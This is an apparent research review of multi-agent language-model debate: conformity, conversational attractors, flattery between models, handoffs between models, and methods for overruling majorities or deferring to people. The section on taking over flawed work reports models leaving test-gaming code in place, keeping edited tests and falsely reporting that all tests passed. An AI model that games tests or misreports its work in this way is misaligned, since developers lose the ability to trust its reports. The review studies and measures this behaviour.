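Ashery and colleagues found a range nearly as wide in real models. The critical mass was as low as 2% with Llama 3 70B and as high as 67% with Llama 2 70B. The Llama 3 70B population had 48 agents, so 2% is a single agent. The other experiments used 24 agents, so 67% is 16 agents, a majority. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical estimates of 10% to 40% and an experiment with human groups that found a threshold of 25%.

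Even within one model, the critical mass depended on which name the population had started with. Each model had a "strong" name, which its populations tended to settle on when they began without any history, and a "weak" one. Overturning the strong name took more committed agents. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B favored the strong name so heavily that they abandoned the weak one without any committed agents.

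This preference can appear in a group even if its agents have none individually. With no history, Llama 3.1 70B picked the letters Q and M about equally often. After one turn, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched its partner's and switched from one that hadn't. After two failed turns, it favored M. An agent that had just picked Q while its partner picked M switched to M 85% of the time, but an agent with the reverse history switched to Q only 45% of the time. Over many turns, this imbalance led the population to settle on M.

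The 2% result is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks, because the single committed agent was pushing the population in a direction it was already inclined to go. If £80 is a mistake the model rarely makes, a few persistent dissenters could be enough to move a group away from it. If £80 is the model's usual answer, it is more like a strong name, and the group may keep drifting back to it. A group of copies is most likely to need help in this second case.

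These percentages don't apply directly to a debate. The naming game rewards agents only for matching their partners, whichever letter they choose. Agents in a debate are supposed to look for the right answer, and a good argument can change an agent's mind no matter how many others disagree. They also usually read everyone's messages instead of meeting one partner at a time. Ashery and colleagues paired agents at random and used only one model in each population. They note that a more structured network could change the results considerably.

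### Breaking agreement without correcting it

A committed dissenter always prevents unanimity because it never joins the rest, so it can look more effective than it is. In the simplified naming game with 10% committed agents, only about 1% of the others had switched to the new name. But two randomly chosen agents disagreed about 20% of the time, up from zero before the committed agents were added. A developer who measured only agreement would therefore overestimate how many agents had changed position.

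Ashery and colleagues found something similar in the real populations. When the committed group was below the critical mass, the population ended up in a mixed state, with the committed agents still using their own name. In a debate with nine agents on £80 and one committed to £75, the group is no longer unanimous, but it still votes nine to one for the wrong answer.

Breaking agreement can still help agents that already have the right answer. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025), which Soffer and colleagues cite, found that models conformed less to a majority when one peer disagreed with it, even if that peer gave a different wrong answer. F might therefore help B keep its answer of £75 by claiming that the coat costs £100. This would not help C, D and E, because it gives them no reason to believe £75.

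A developer can check whether F has broken up a consensus by comparing the agents' agreement with and without F. Checking whether F has corrected anything requires leaving out F's own answer and counting how many of the other agents moved from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong. The right-to-wrong count is especially important when F is a committed agent, since it will push just as hard when it is mistaken. In the naming game, committed agents could take over a population even though they were promoting an arbitrary letter.

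Permanent dissent also removes a useful warning sign. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues collected, groups that agreed in the first round were right about 82% of the time, while groups that needed more rounds were right about 46% of the time. Much of that difference probably arises because easy questions produce quick agreement, but the developer can still use the speed of agreement to decide which answers to check. If F always objects, no group ever agrees in the first round. The simplest fix is to let F speak but count only the other agents when checking for agreement.

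On a contested question, F can be useful even when there are too few dissenters to move the majority, but only if the output can include a minority view, which a majority vote can't.

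## Open-ended conversations between different models

Two agents discussing whether schools should require uniforms can't check their answers by redoing a sum. After a while, most of what they read is their own conversation. If one message is slightly more flattering than the last, the reply may be more flattering still.

Suppose each reply multiplies the flattery in the previous message by a fixed factor. With two copies of a model whose factor is 1.2, flattery grows about 38-fold over 20 messages (1.2²⁰). With a factor of 0.9, it falls to 12% of its starting level. When two different models take turns, flattery grows only if the product of their factors is greater than 1. Factors of 1.2 and 0.8 multiply it by 0.96 every two messages, so it slowly fades. These numbers are invented, and real agents read the whole conversation, not just the previous message, but the example shows why changing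 one partner might stop a loop of growing flattery.

An attractor is a region of style or behaviour to which a model's long conversations repeatedly return. Even a single model can have one. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite an experiment in which repeatedly paraphrasing a text ended in a steady alternation between two versions.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

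The best-known attractor appeared when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other. Its developer, Anthropic, described it in the model's May 2025 system card, a report on testing before release. In 200 conversations of 30 turns with no set task, the copies nearly always turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the end most were exchanging Sanskrit words, emoji, blank messages or thoughts on cosmic unity. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

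Copies of Claude that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. Giving Claude a job was a less reliable way to prevent that stage. In automated safety tests with specific tasks or roles, about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns. A partner with a different purpose didn't always prevent it either. In one of these tests, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude moved from planning a hidden criminal network to reciting Buddhist phrases.

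Later models got stuck in other ways. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, Anthropic again ran 200 conversations of 30 turns per model, each opening with some version of an invitation to act freely.

| Model | How conversations ended | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
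| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Spiritual bliss no longer appeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Some pairs began by inventing a small task, but it faded within a few turns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists no section on conversations between copies.

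Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to a game in which an AI system repeatedly copies a picture until it becomes a caricature. As Ko and Geiping summarise the argument, each copy of the model responds with a slightly more positive tone than its partner's, which corresponds to a factor above 1 in the earlier example. This explains why the positive tone grows, but not why one generation of models drifted towards spirituality and another towards emoji.

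### How far two models pull each other

Ko and Geiping tested whether such tendencies persist when the partner is a different model. They ran 20-turn conversations on 20 controversial topics, ranging from the death penalty to Pokémon Go. The prompts gave one agent a belief in favour of the proposal and the other a belief against it. Both agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed-play.

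The main comparisons cover seven models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1. Most are small, and none is among today's leading models.

The researchers turned each message into a sentence embedding of 384 numbers. From each embedding they subtracted the average for its topic, so that they could compare messages on different topics, such as zoos and corporate tax. They took each agent's last message as its end point.

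Let *a* and *b* be the end points of models A and B in self-play, and *a′* and *b′* their end points when they talk to each other. The three measures are

*pull on A* = (*a′* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|²

*dominance of A over B* = *pull on B* − *pull on A*

*contraction* = 1 − |*a′* − *b′*| / |*a* − *b*|

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and the vertical bars denote length. A pull of 0 means A has not moved along the line towards B's usual end point, and a pull of 1 means it has moved the whole way. Dominance is positive if B moves further towards A than A moves towards B. Contraction is 0 if the models end as far apart as they do in self-play, 100% if they end in the same place, and negative if they end further apart.

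GPT-4.1 nano talked only to GPT-4o mini, so we can calculate how far each model in that pair moved. Suppose their self-play end points are 10 units apart, with GPT-4o mini at 0 and GPT-4.1 nano at 10. The pull on GPT-4.1 nano is 0.665, which moves it 6.65 units, to 3.35. GPT-4o mini's dominance is 0.364, so the pull on it must be 0.665 − 0.364 = 0.301, which moves it to 3.01.

The two models are now only about 0.3 units apart along the line. The total distance between them has shrunk by 68.0% but is still 3.2 units, so most of it must be perpendicular to the line. These figures are averages over topics, so individual conversations will differ.

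Sideways movement was common in all pairs, averaging 0.82 of the distance between the self-play end points. Ordinary variation between topics alone would produce about 0.75, so most of this movement is not evidence that two models together reached ideas that neither reaches when talking with a copy of itself.

| Pair | Contraction | Dominant model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4o mini, by 0.364 |
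| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% | GPT-4o mini, by 0.245 |
| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku | 36.6% | Claude Haiku, by 0.484 |
| GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku | 32.2% | Claude Haiku, by 0.507 |
| Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku | 26.9% | Neither clearly |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% | Claude Haiku, by 0.538 |
| Grok 4.1 and Claude Haiku | 2.3% | Claude Haiku, by 0.263 |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% | Gemini Flash, by 0.332 |

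Different models usually drew closer, but how much depended heavily on which models were paired. The mean contraction over all 17 pairs was 23.6%. The six pairs that included Grok contracted by only 7% on average, while the other 11 contracted by 33%. Grok and Qwen count as two pairs because they appear in both orders, with similar results.

Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.266, and clearly dominated four of its five partners. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.665, but that figure comes from a single partner, made by the same company. A model can influence its partner's style without the two becoming much more alike. Nemotron, a small Nvidia model, moved much further towards Haiku's usual end point than Haiku moved towards Nemotron's, yet the pair ended almost as far apart as in self-play.

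### How solid the measurements are

With a different embedding model, the pairs still contracted on average, by about 26.5%, and ranked in roughly the same order, although Grok and Gemini Flash now clearly moved apart. The order of the calculation affects the results more. Averaging the end points over topics before measuring distances raises mean contraction to 44.0% and changes which model is dominant in 7 of the 17 pairs. Ko and Geiping sensibly measure distances for each topic separately first.

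The pull figures lack a baseline. Repeated self-play doesn't always end in the same place, and the formula measures pull from wherever a model happened to finish. If that end point was unusual, a more typical one in mixed-play will often look like movement towards the partner. In an embedding with hundreds of numbers, the pull to expect when the partner has no effect at all is roughly

*chance pull on A* ≈ *s*² / (*d*² + *s*² + *t*²)

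where *s* and *t* are the typical chance variations in the end points of A and B, and *d* is the distance between the places where they usually finish. If all three are equal, the chance pull is one third, which is more than Haiku's 0.266. Ko and Geiping calculated a baseline for sideways movement but not for pull, so nobody can tell how much of each figure reflects influence.

Contraction largely avoids this problem because chance variation affects both distances it compares. Some differences between models also look real. For example, Haiku's end points vary about as much across topics as Grok's, but the pull on Haiku is half as large.

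The models have different tendencies, but their end points overlap a good deal. On a standard clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1, grouping the end points by model scored only 0.07. Ko and Geiping support the claim that each model has its own attractor with a separation score, which is above 1 for every model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score can't fall below 1. It divides the distance to the nearest other model's end points by the model's own spread, and that distance already includes the spread.

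### Flattery and talk about the conversation

Distances don't show what one model picked up from another. Ko and Geiping therefore had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each message for traits such as agreement and flattery. They compared each model's average score with a given partner to its average in self-play. The table shows how much each model changed its partners' messages:

| Influencing model | Agreement (−1 to 1) | Flattery (0 to 1) | Comments on the conversation (0 to 1) | New counter-evidence (0 to 1) |
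|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | −0.076 | −0.040 | +0.151 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.060 | +0.080 | −0.002 | −0.019 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | +0.039 | +0.116 | +0.021 | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.278 | −0.041 | +0.025 | +0.037 |
| Nemotron | +0.167 | −0.020 | +0.035 | −0.023 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.109 | +0.097 | +0.003 | +0.017 |

Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini made the models they talked with use more flattery. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini and GPT-4o mini began by expressing appreciation for each other's points. By the end, they were thanking each other in nearly identical words and hardly arguing.

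Haiku's partners talked more about the conversation itself, as Haiku also tends to do. Such comments rose from about 7% of the argumentative moves in Haiku's opening turns to 48% in its closing ones. In separate tests by Anthropic, copies of Haiku 4.5 that talked freely also made the conversation itself their main topic half the time.

This habit can look like dissent. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku pointed out that the two agents had slipped from arguing into solving problems together, and asked whether they had tested their agreement. Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and agreed. Haiku later described a cycle in which Gemini absorbed each complication Haiku raised, and Gemini accepted that too. The debate about phones didn't restart, because Gemini simply agreed with the objections. An assigned devil's advocate could get the same response.

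The model that influences its partners most isn't necessarily the best one for sustaining an argument. Haiku's partners offered slightly less new counter-evidence than they did in self-play. Grok's partners agreed much less than in self-play and offered slightly more counter-evidence. That makes Grok a better candidate for interrupting mutual praise, although the scores don't measure the quality of the disagreement or counter-evidence.

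### What became of the assigned sides

The conversations started as debates, but the agents mostly stopped debating. Between the first few turns and the last few, average agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on the scale from −1 to 1, and rebuttals fell from 16% of argumentative moves to 6%. The agents also hedged less, but four of the six models scored lower at the end for how directly and confidently they committed to their claims.

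Other models have drifted from their assigned characters even sooner. Ko and Geiping cite *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), which found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other.

After every turn, Ko and Geiping had each agent read the conversation so far and rate, from 1 to 5, its agreement with six statements such as "I support tuition-free public college." Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral whichever side they had started on. In some conversations, GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. Grok kept a strong position throughout.

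An agent that softens its position hasn't necessarily failed. The prompts gave each agent a belief and asked for thoughtful contributions, but didn't tell it to win or hold its ground. An agent that opposes free college because of the cost might reasonably become less sure after reading about student debt. The questionnaire can't distinguish that from giving in for the sake of harmony. One test would be to give the agent the same opposing arguments in a single document, without a friendly partner, and see whether its position changes as much.

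Grok's steadiness is also hard to interpret. When Ko and Geiping let copies of a model discuss the topics without assigned sides, Grok settled on a more supportive position than other models, while Haiku stayed slightly on the opposing side. So when Grok held a supportive role, it may have been expressing a view it would have given anyway. Having Grok defend a view it doesn't otherwise favour would better test whether it can keep an assigned role.

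### Similar messages, different positions

Grok's text sometimes became more like its partner's while their stated positions remained different. This can happen because an embedding reflects tone, structure and subject as well as the conclusion. One agent might write "You raise a fair point about cost, but uniforms still help poorer families," and the other "You raise a fair point about poorer families, but uniforms still cost too much." The two messages would probably have similar embeddings despite reaching opposite conclusions. Two agents that both favour uniforms could have very different embeddings if one writes a list of statistics and the other a poem.

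Overlap in wording between consecutive messages, where 1 would mean identical wording, rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron, but only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings, stayed flat or fell in several cases. A developer who tracks only one of these measures could mistake a change in style for a change in opinion, or miss that a conversation has become repetitive.

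The questionnaire records only what an agent reports. Ko and Geiping also asked agents how correct each statement was, without asking for their own view, and got very similar answers. This makes it less likely that the agents were only continuing to play a role in the questionnaire, but both versions followed the same conversation, which could have influenced both sets of answers.

### Replacing a partner and adding a third agent

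Mixed-play replaces one of two copies of a model with a different model. But adding F to a running conversation keeps both original agents, and they continue to reinforce each other. Neither Anthropic nor Ko and Geiping added a third model to a two-agent conversation, so their results don't directly show what F would do.

The flattery example suggests that F would have to reduce flattery more as an added speaker than as a replacement. In the example, two copies with a factor of 1.2 each are talking. If F replaces one of them, flattery fades as long as F's factor is below 0.83, because 1.2 × 0.83 is about 1. If F joins as a third speaker and the agents take turns, each round multiplies flattery by 1.2 × 1.2 × F's factor, so F's factor has to be below 0.69 for flattery to fade. An F with a factor of 0.8 would make flattery fade as a replacement but would only slow its growth as an addition.

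| | F replaces a copy | F joins both copies |
|---|---|---|
| Change per round when F's factor is 0.8 | 0.96 (fades) | 1.15 (grows) |
| Highest factor at which flattery doesn't grow | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The example assumes that F's factor stays the same, but Ko and Geiping's results give little reason to expect that, since every model in mixed-play moved at least somewhat by their measure. Because two copies set the tone, F may adopt their style before they adopt F's. Larger groups can also develop norms. Soffer and colleagues recount that investigators reported strong pressure to conform to emerging group norms among one developer's agents in July 2026.

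F could also do better than the example suggests, because its message might introduce a fact or question that gives the other two something to discuss besides each other. A single multiplying factor can't represent that effect. Opus 4's conversations were most prone to drift when they had no outside task, so any new material F brings may matter more than its change in tone.

A direct test would run the same two-agent conversation with no added agent, with F, and with another copy of one of the original models. The extra copy would show how much of any effect comes from having another speaker. As with votes, researchers should leave F's contributions out of the comparison.

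They would also need to read what the agents wrote. If F is Haiku, the conversation about uniforms might move a long way in embedding space because the agents start discussing how the discussion is going. They could count the relevant considerations about uniforms that the original agents raise, answer or change their minds about to see whether F had helped with the assigned question.

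## Whether the added agent reads the conversation first

If F joins the conversation about school uniforms after 20 messages, the developer has to decide whether F reads them before giving its own view. If F reads them, it learns what the others have argued and where they went wrong, but it also sees the text that changed the others' views.

F has to read the conversation to make some corrections, because it can't object to an argument it hasn't seen. The conversation may also contain facts that the original question left out. In the coat debate, suppose a customer later mentions that the 25% cut applies only to coats priced above £110. The coat costs £100 after the rise, so it gets no cut and the right answer is £100. An agent that read only the original question would still answer £75.

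The tally model gives a rough idea of how much reading the conversation can weaken a correct belief. The outsider in that model started with tallies of 4.5 for the right answer and 0.5 for the wrong one, a belief of 0.90 in the right answer. If it arrives after three rounds and reads 15 answers from the five copies, six of them right, its belief falls to (4.5 + 6)/(5 + 15), or about 0.53, before it writes anything. The model ignores arguments, so an agent that checks the arithmetic could do better. But teams gain most from their first exchange, so much of what a latecomer reads is probably repetition.

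### What a model takes over from its predecessor

The closest experiments are on handoffs, in which one model replaces another and receives the existing conversation. They are only indirect evidence about an added agent, because the new model in a handoff usually sees the earlier replies as its own. An added agent would see them as other agents' messages, and those agents would still be there to respond.

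In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) tested whether a model that takes over a conversation picks up the previous model's style. In eight-turn chats, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first four replies, and another model wrote the rest. The user's messages were scripted, so they didn't depend on which model was answering. Tian trained a classifier to recognise which of 11 models had written a text, then used it to score how much the fifth reply resembled the first model's writing.

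The handoff raised the log-odds of the first model by 6.52, which multiplies the odds by about 680. The odds start very low, so odds of one to a million, for example, become only about one to 1,500. The increase was still large enough to hide many substitutions. The classifier recognised 97% of DeepSeek's replies as not Sonnet's when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% when it had taken over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

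The new models were imitating style. When a third model paraphrased the first four replies, the shift shrank by 2.7 or 4.3 log-odds, depending on the paraphraser. The fifth reply moved towards the third model instead when that model rewrote the first four in its own style.

It is unclear how long the imitation lasts. Tian reports a shift of 6.24 six turns after the handoff, almost as large as at the start, but also says the shift decays within one or two turns and stays above zero up to turn 12. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so a developer can't count on F's own style returning. The choice of model makes a clearer difference. Sonnet and Sol shifted by only 3.98 and 0.21 when they took over conversations begun by open-weight models, while open-weight models shifted by 6.8 to 12.9.

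A model can copy a style without copying the judgement behind it. Tian also asked the new models to flip a coin or pick a random number, and their choices didn't move towards the first model's. But a long conversation changed some models' choices even when they had written every reply themselves. When asked for a random digit, Gemma chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. A developer who has tested F only on isolated questions therefore can't be sure how it will answer after reading a transcript, whoever wrote the transcript.

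### Inherited habits

A transcript can also change how a model works. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave agents sequences of linked tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search. They replaced the model after about a quarter, half or three quarters of each sequence. To measure habits, they counted things such as the number of words in a search query, and calculated

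*shift* = (*new model after the handoff* − *new model normally*) / (*old model normally* − *new model normally*)

If the old model normally writes ten-word queries and the new model normally writes four-word queries, the new model has a shift of 0.5 when it starts writing seven-word queries.

Models picked up both good and bad habits from the history they inherited. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions the budget and checks its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the small model's history, it did these things almost as rarely as the small model. When the small model inherited the larger model's history, it began writing more detailed queries, and in one case it bought the right item when it would otherwise have failed.

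The researchers then changed what the new model received. They passed on the full history, the history without the old model's reasoning, or a summary of each completed task. The scores are the average percentage of the remaining tasks that the new model completed:

| Old model → new model | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
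| Qwen3.5-4B → DeepSeek | 38.6% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek → Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2% | 15.1% | 16.9% |

Strong models did best with summaries of a weak model's work, and the weak model did best with a strong model's full history. If this applies to added agents, one that is stronger than the group should read a summary, and one that is weaker should read the full conversation.

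Even with summaries, the strong models did worse than when they handled every task from the start. Inherited habits may be only part of the reason, since the new model also had to build on the old one's purchases and plans. Choi, Hwang and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing only runs in which both models had succeeded and failed at the same earlier tasks. The pattern remained, although the effects were smaller. But two wrong purchases can cause different problems later, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of habits from those of earlier purchases and plans.

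When two models took turns, summarising only the weaker model's work and keeping the stronger model's in full improved the score. Averaged over the 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order, the score was 37.0% with this method and 30.6% with full histories. It was 34.6% when both models' earlier work was summarised at each switch to the stronger model. The stronger model then had only summaries of its own earlier work, so it probably lost details it could have used. A developer could prepare a transcript for F in the same way, but would need to know which agents are better.

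### Taking over flawed work

F would usually join because the group's work might contain a mistake. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested models that inherit such work. In their takeover tasks, a weaker model has cheated on a coding test, written a false record or gone along with misconduct. The new model has to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it.

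Five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Some of the gap reflects the extra repair work in a takeover. Takeover pass rates ranged from 98% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Most failures were in coding, where the five models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of those failures, the cheat was still in the final code, often even though the new model had seen it. In one task, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input, so that the program would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 took over, called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and left the faulty test failing. In a similar task, where the earlier model had edited the test itself, Opus restored the test and Astra kept the edit.

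When Wu, Pappu and colleagues showed the new model a list of what its predecessor had changed, edited tests remained in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17. The list helped much less with the other kind of cheat, code written to satisfy a faulty test, which remained in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22.

The 81% is less discouraging for F than it looks, because F might only need to report the problem. A model that named the cheat and left it in place failed the benchmark, but in a group another agent could act on the warning. The developer would need to give some agent that job, since otherwise they might all mention the flaw without fixing it.

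### Running F twice

A developer can run F's model twice to get both an independent answer and one informed by the conversation. The first instance receives the question and the relevant facts, but none of the agents' opinions. The second reads the conversation and responds to it. If the first answers £75 and the second £80, the conversation may have changed the model's answer, but the two could also differ by chance, so the developer should repeat the comparison.

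Somebody has to separate the facts from the opinions, and a careless summary can let in opinions or leave out facts. If the summary says that the shop "reversed" its price rise, the supposedly independent instance has already read C's mistake. Two people checked paraphrases from Tian's experiment for missing content. They agreed that important content was missing from an estimated 6% of them, and at least one of the two found it missing from 18%.

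Having agents answer privately first also does nothing by itself if the group's decision depends only on the last round. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B in which every agent answered before reading the others' answers. The agents still unanimously agreed on a wrong answer at the end for 23.9% of the questions on which they initially disagreed.

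The simplest way to use the private answers is to vote on them and skip the discussion. In the large comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams did slightly better with this kind of vote than with debate. But Wang, Xie and colleagues found that debate followed by a vote was more accurate than a vote alone. Their three agents wrote 12 answers over four rounds of debate, so this result would count against the earlier one only if the vote alone also used 12 answers.

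A vote also discards F's reasoning, even if that reasoning would have convinced C. On a contested question, the private answers are more useful as a record than as votes. If F mentions the cost of uniforms for large families in its first answer but not in its later messages, a person can check whether anyone answered the point or F just dropped it.

### Choosing who reads whom

Another option is to let the other agents read F's messages while F reads none of theirs. In the tally model, F, the outsider, then keeps its belief of 0.90. After three exchanges, the copies rise from 0.40 to 0.51 and the group average reaches 0.59. When all the agents read each other's messages, the copies reached only 0.48 and the average stayed at 0.50. But F can't answer objections it hasn't read, and if it is wrong, it will mislead the group just as steadily.

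Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, train a program to decide who reads whom after each round. The program first compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning using sentence embeddings. This gives each pair a similarity *e* between 0 and 1. For agent *i* in a group of *V* agents, with *E* as the sum of its similarities to the others, it then calculates

*tendency to consult agent j* = *e*ᵢⱼ / (*E* + *V*)

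*uncertainty* = *V* / (*E* + *V*)

A selector turns these numbers into a probability that each agent will read each of the others. A second component sets how random each agent's next answer is. Both learn by trial and error from debates on questions with known answers, and their reward depends on whether the final answer is right. Wu, Song and colleagues report that the method outperforms existing debate methods, with fewer tokens, on four mathematical and four question-answering tasks.

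The selector doesn't see the question or the answers. When five agents agree completely, its inputs include an *E* of 4 and an uncertainty of 5/9, the lowest possible value, whether they agree on £75 or on £80. The selector also receives each agent's identity, so it could learn that F is usually worth reading, but it has little evidence of whether F is right this time. It would probably learn less in a group of identical copies, where no agent is more reliable than another.

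### Overruling the majority

A developer can also let the agents talk freely and correct the vote afterwards. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when a lone dissenter should overrule the majority. Its three agents came from different companies, and each had its own persona. The agents answered privately, debated for two rounds and had to state whether they had changed position and why.

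If the final vote is two to one, the method describes the debate with 22 features. These include whether the minority held its position throughout, whether it brought new arguments and how many agents changed their answers. A program that combines many small decision trees then estimates the probability that the minority is right. If the estimate is above a threshold, the minority's answer replaces the majority's.

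The agents split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the minority was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%), so always siding with the dissenter would be a bad rule. The method did much better, with corrections making up 81.2% of the overturned votes that changed whether the final answer was right. It produced a net gain on all six datasets.

He and colleagues also had a language model read the debates and choose the winner. It picked correct minority answers more often, but it overturned so many correct majorities that accuracy fell below that of the plain vote. They think this is because the judge shares the debaters' blind spots. Their own method only partly avoids this problem, since GPT-4o judges the agents' reasoning to produce eight of the 22 features.

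For each dataset, they chose the threshold that gave the largest net gain while preserving at least 95% of correct majorities. A threshold chosen this way will look better on the questions used to choose it than on new ones, so a developer should check it on fresh questions.

The method never overturns a unanimous answer. If F privately answers £75 but then gives in and answers £80, the group is unanimous and the method keeps that answer, even though F's first answer is still in the log. The method also can't help when both sides of a split are wrong. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the majority and minority answers would have raised accuracy only from 74.3% to 84.3%.

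The program might also misjudge an assigned dissenter. It can learn that when an agent holds its position for two rounds, the agent may have a good reason to. But F's persistence isn't evidence of a good reason if F has been told never to concede, so the developer would have to retrain the program on debates that include F.

### Withholding a decision

Sometimes the best use of F's disagreement is to stop the group from acting. *Conformal social choice*, the method in *From Debate to Decision*, passes uncertain cases to a person. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and the method averages these across agents and keeps every answer whose average is above a cutoff. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole case.

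The developer sets the cutoff using questions with known answers. Each question gets a score equal to 1 minus the average probability that the agents gave to the right answer. With 99 such questions and a target of 95%, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as the cutoff. If a new question is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the order, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is no higher than the cutoff and the method keeps the right answer.

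Suppose the 95th score is 0.70, so the method keeps answers with an average probability of at least 0.30. In the coat debate, five copies give £80 an average probability of 0.75 and £75 an average of 0.25, so only £80 passes and the system acts on it. If F joins and gives £75 a probability of 0.90 and £80 a probability of 0.10, the averages become 0.64 for £80 and 0.36 for £75. Both answers now pass, so the question goes to a person, even though the five copies haven't changed their probabilities. In practice, the developer would have to recalculate the cutoff with F in the group.

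| | Average for £80 | Average for £75 | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies | 0.75 | 0.25 | Acts on £80 |
| Five copies and F | 0.64 | 0.36 | Asks a person |

In the experiments, 586 debates ended in agreement on a wrong answer, and the method withheld a decision in 81.9% of them. It would have accepted the wrong answer in the other 18%, just over 100 debates. A system that referred every debate to a person would catch all 586, so the developer also has to count how many correct answers the method withholds.

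On the professional exam questions, the answers that the system accepted before the final round were between 90.0% and 96.8% accurate, depending on the subject. That was up to 22.1 points higher than when the system acted as soon as the agents agreed. The accepted answers were more accurate because the harder questions had gone to a person, and Wang, Xie and colleagues say that the agents didn't reason any better.

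The 95% guarantee means that the right answer is among those kept in at least 95% of cases on average. When only one answer is left, that answer isn't necessarily 95% likely to be right. The guarantee holds only when the developer chooses the round in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round with one answer left. Simpler rules, such as asking a person whenever the highest average probability is too low, caught wrong agreements about as well, but they don't provide the guarantee or the list of remaining answers.

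The calibration needs questions with right answers, so it can't set a cutoff for a question like whether schools should require uniforms. A developer can still choose not to force a decision. If F's private answer opposes the group's conclusion, the system can give the reader both positions with their reasons.
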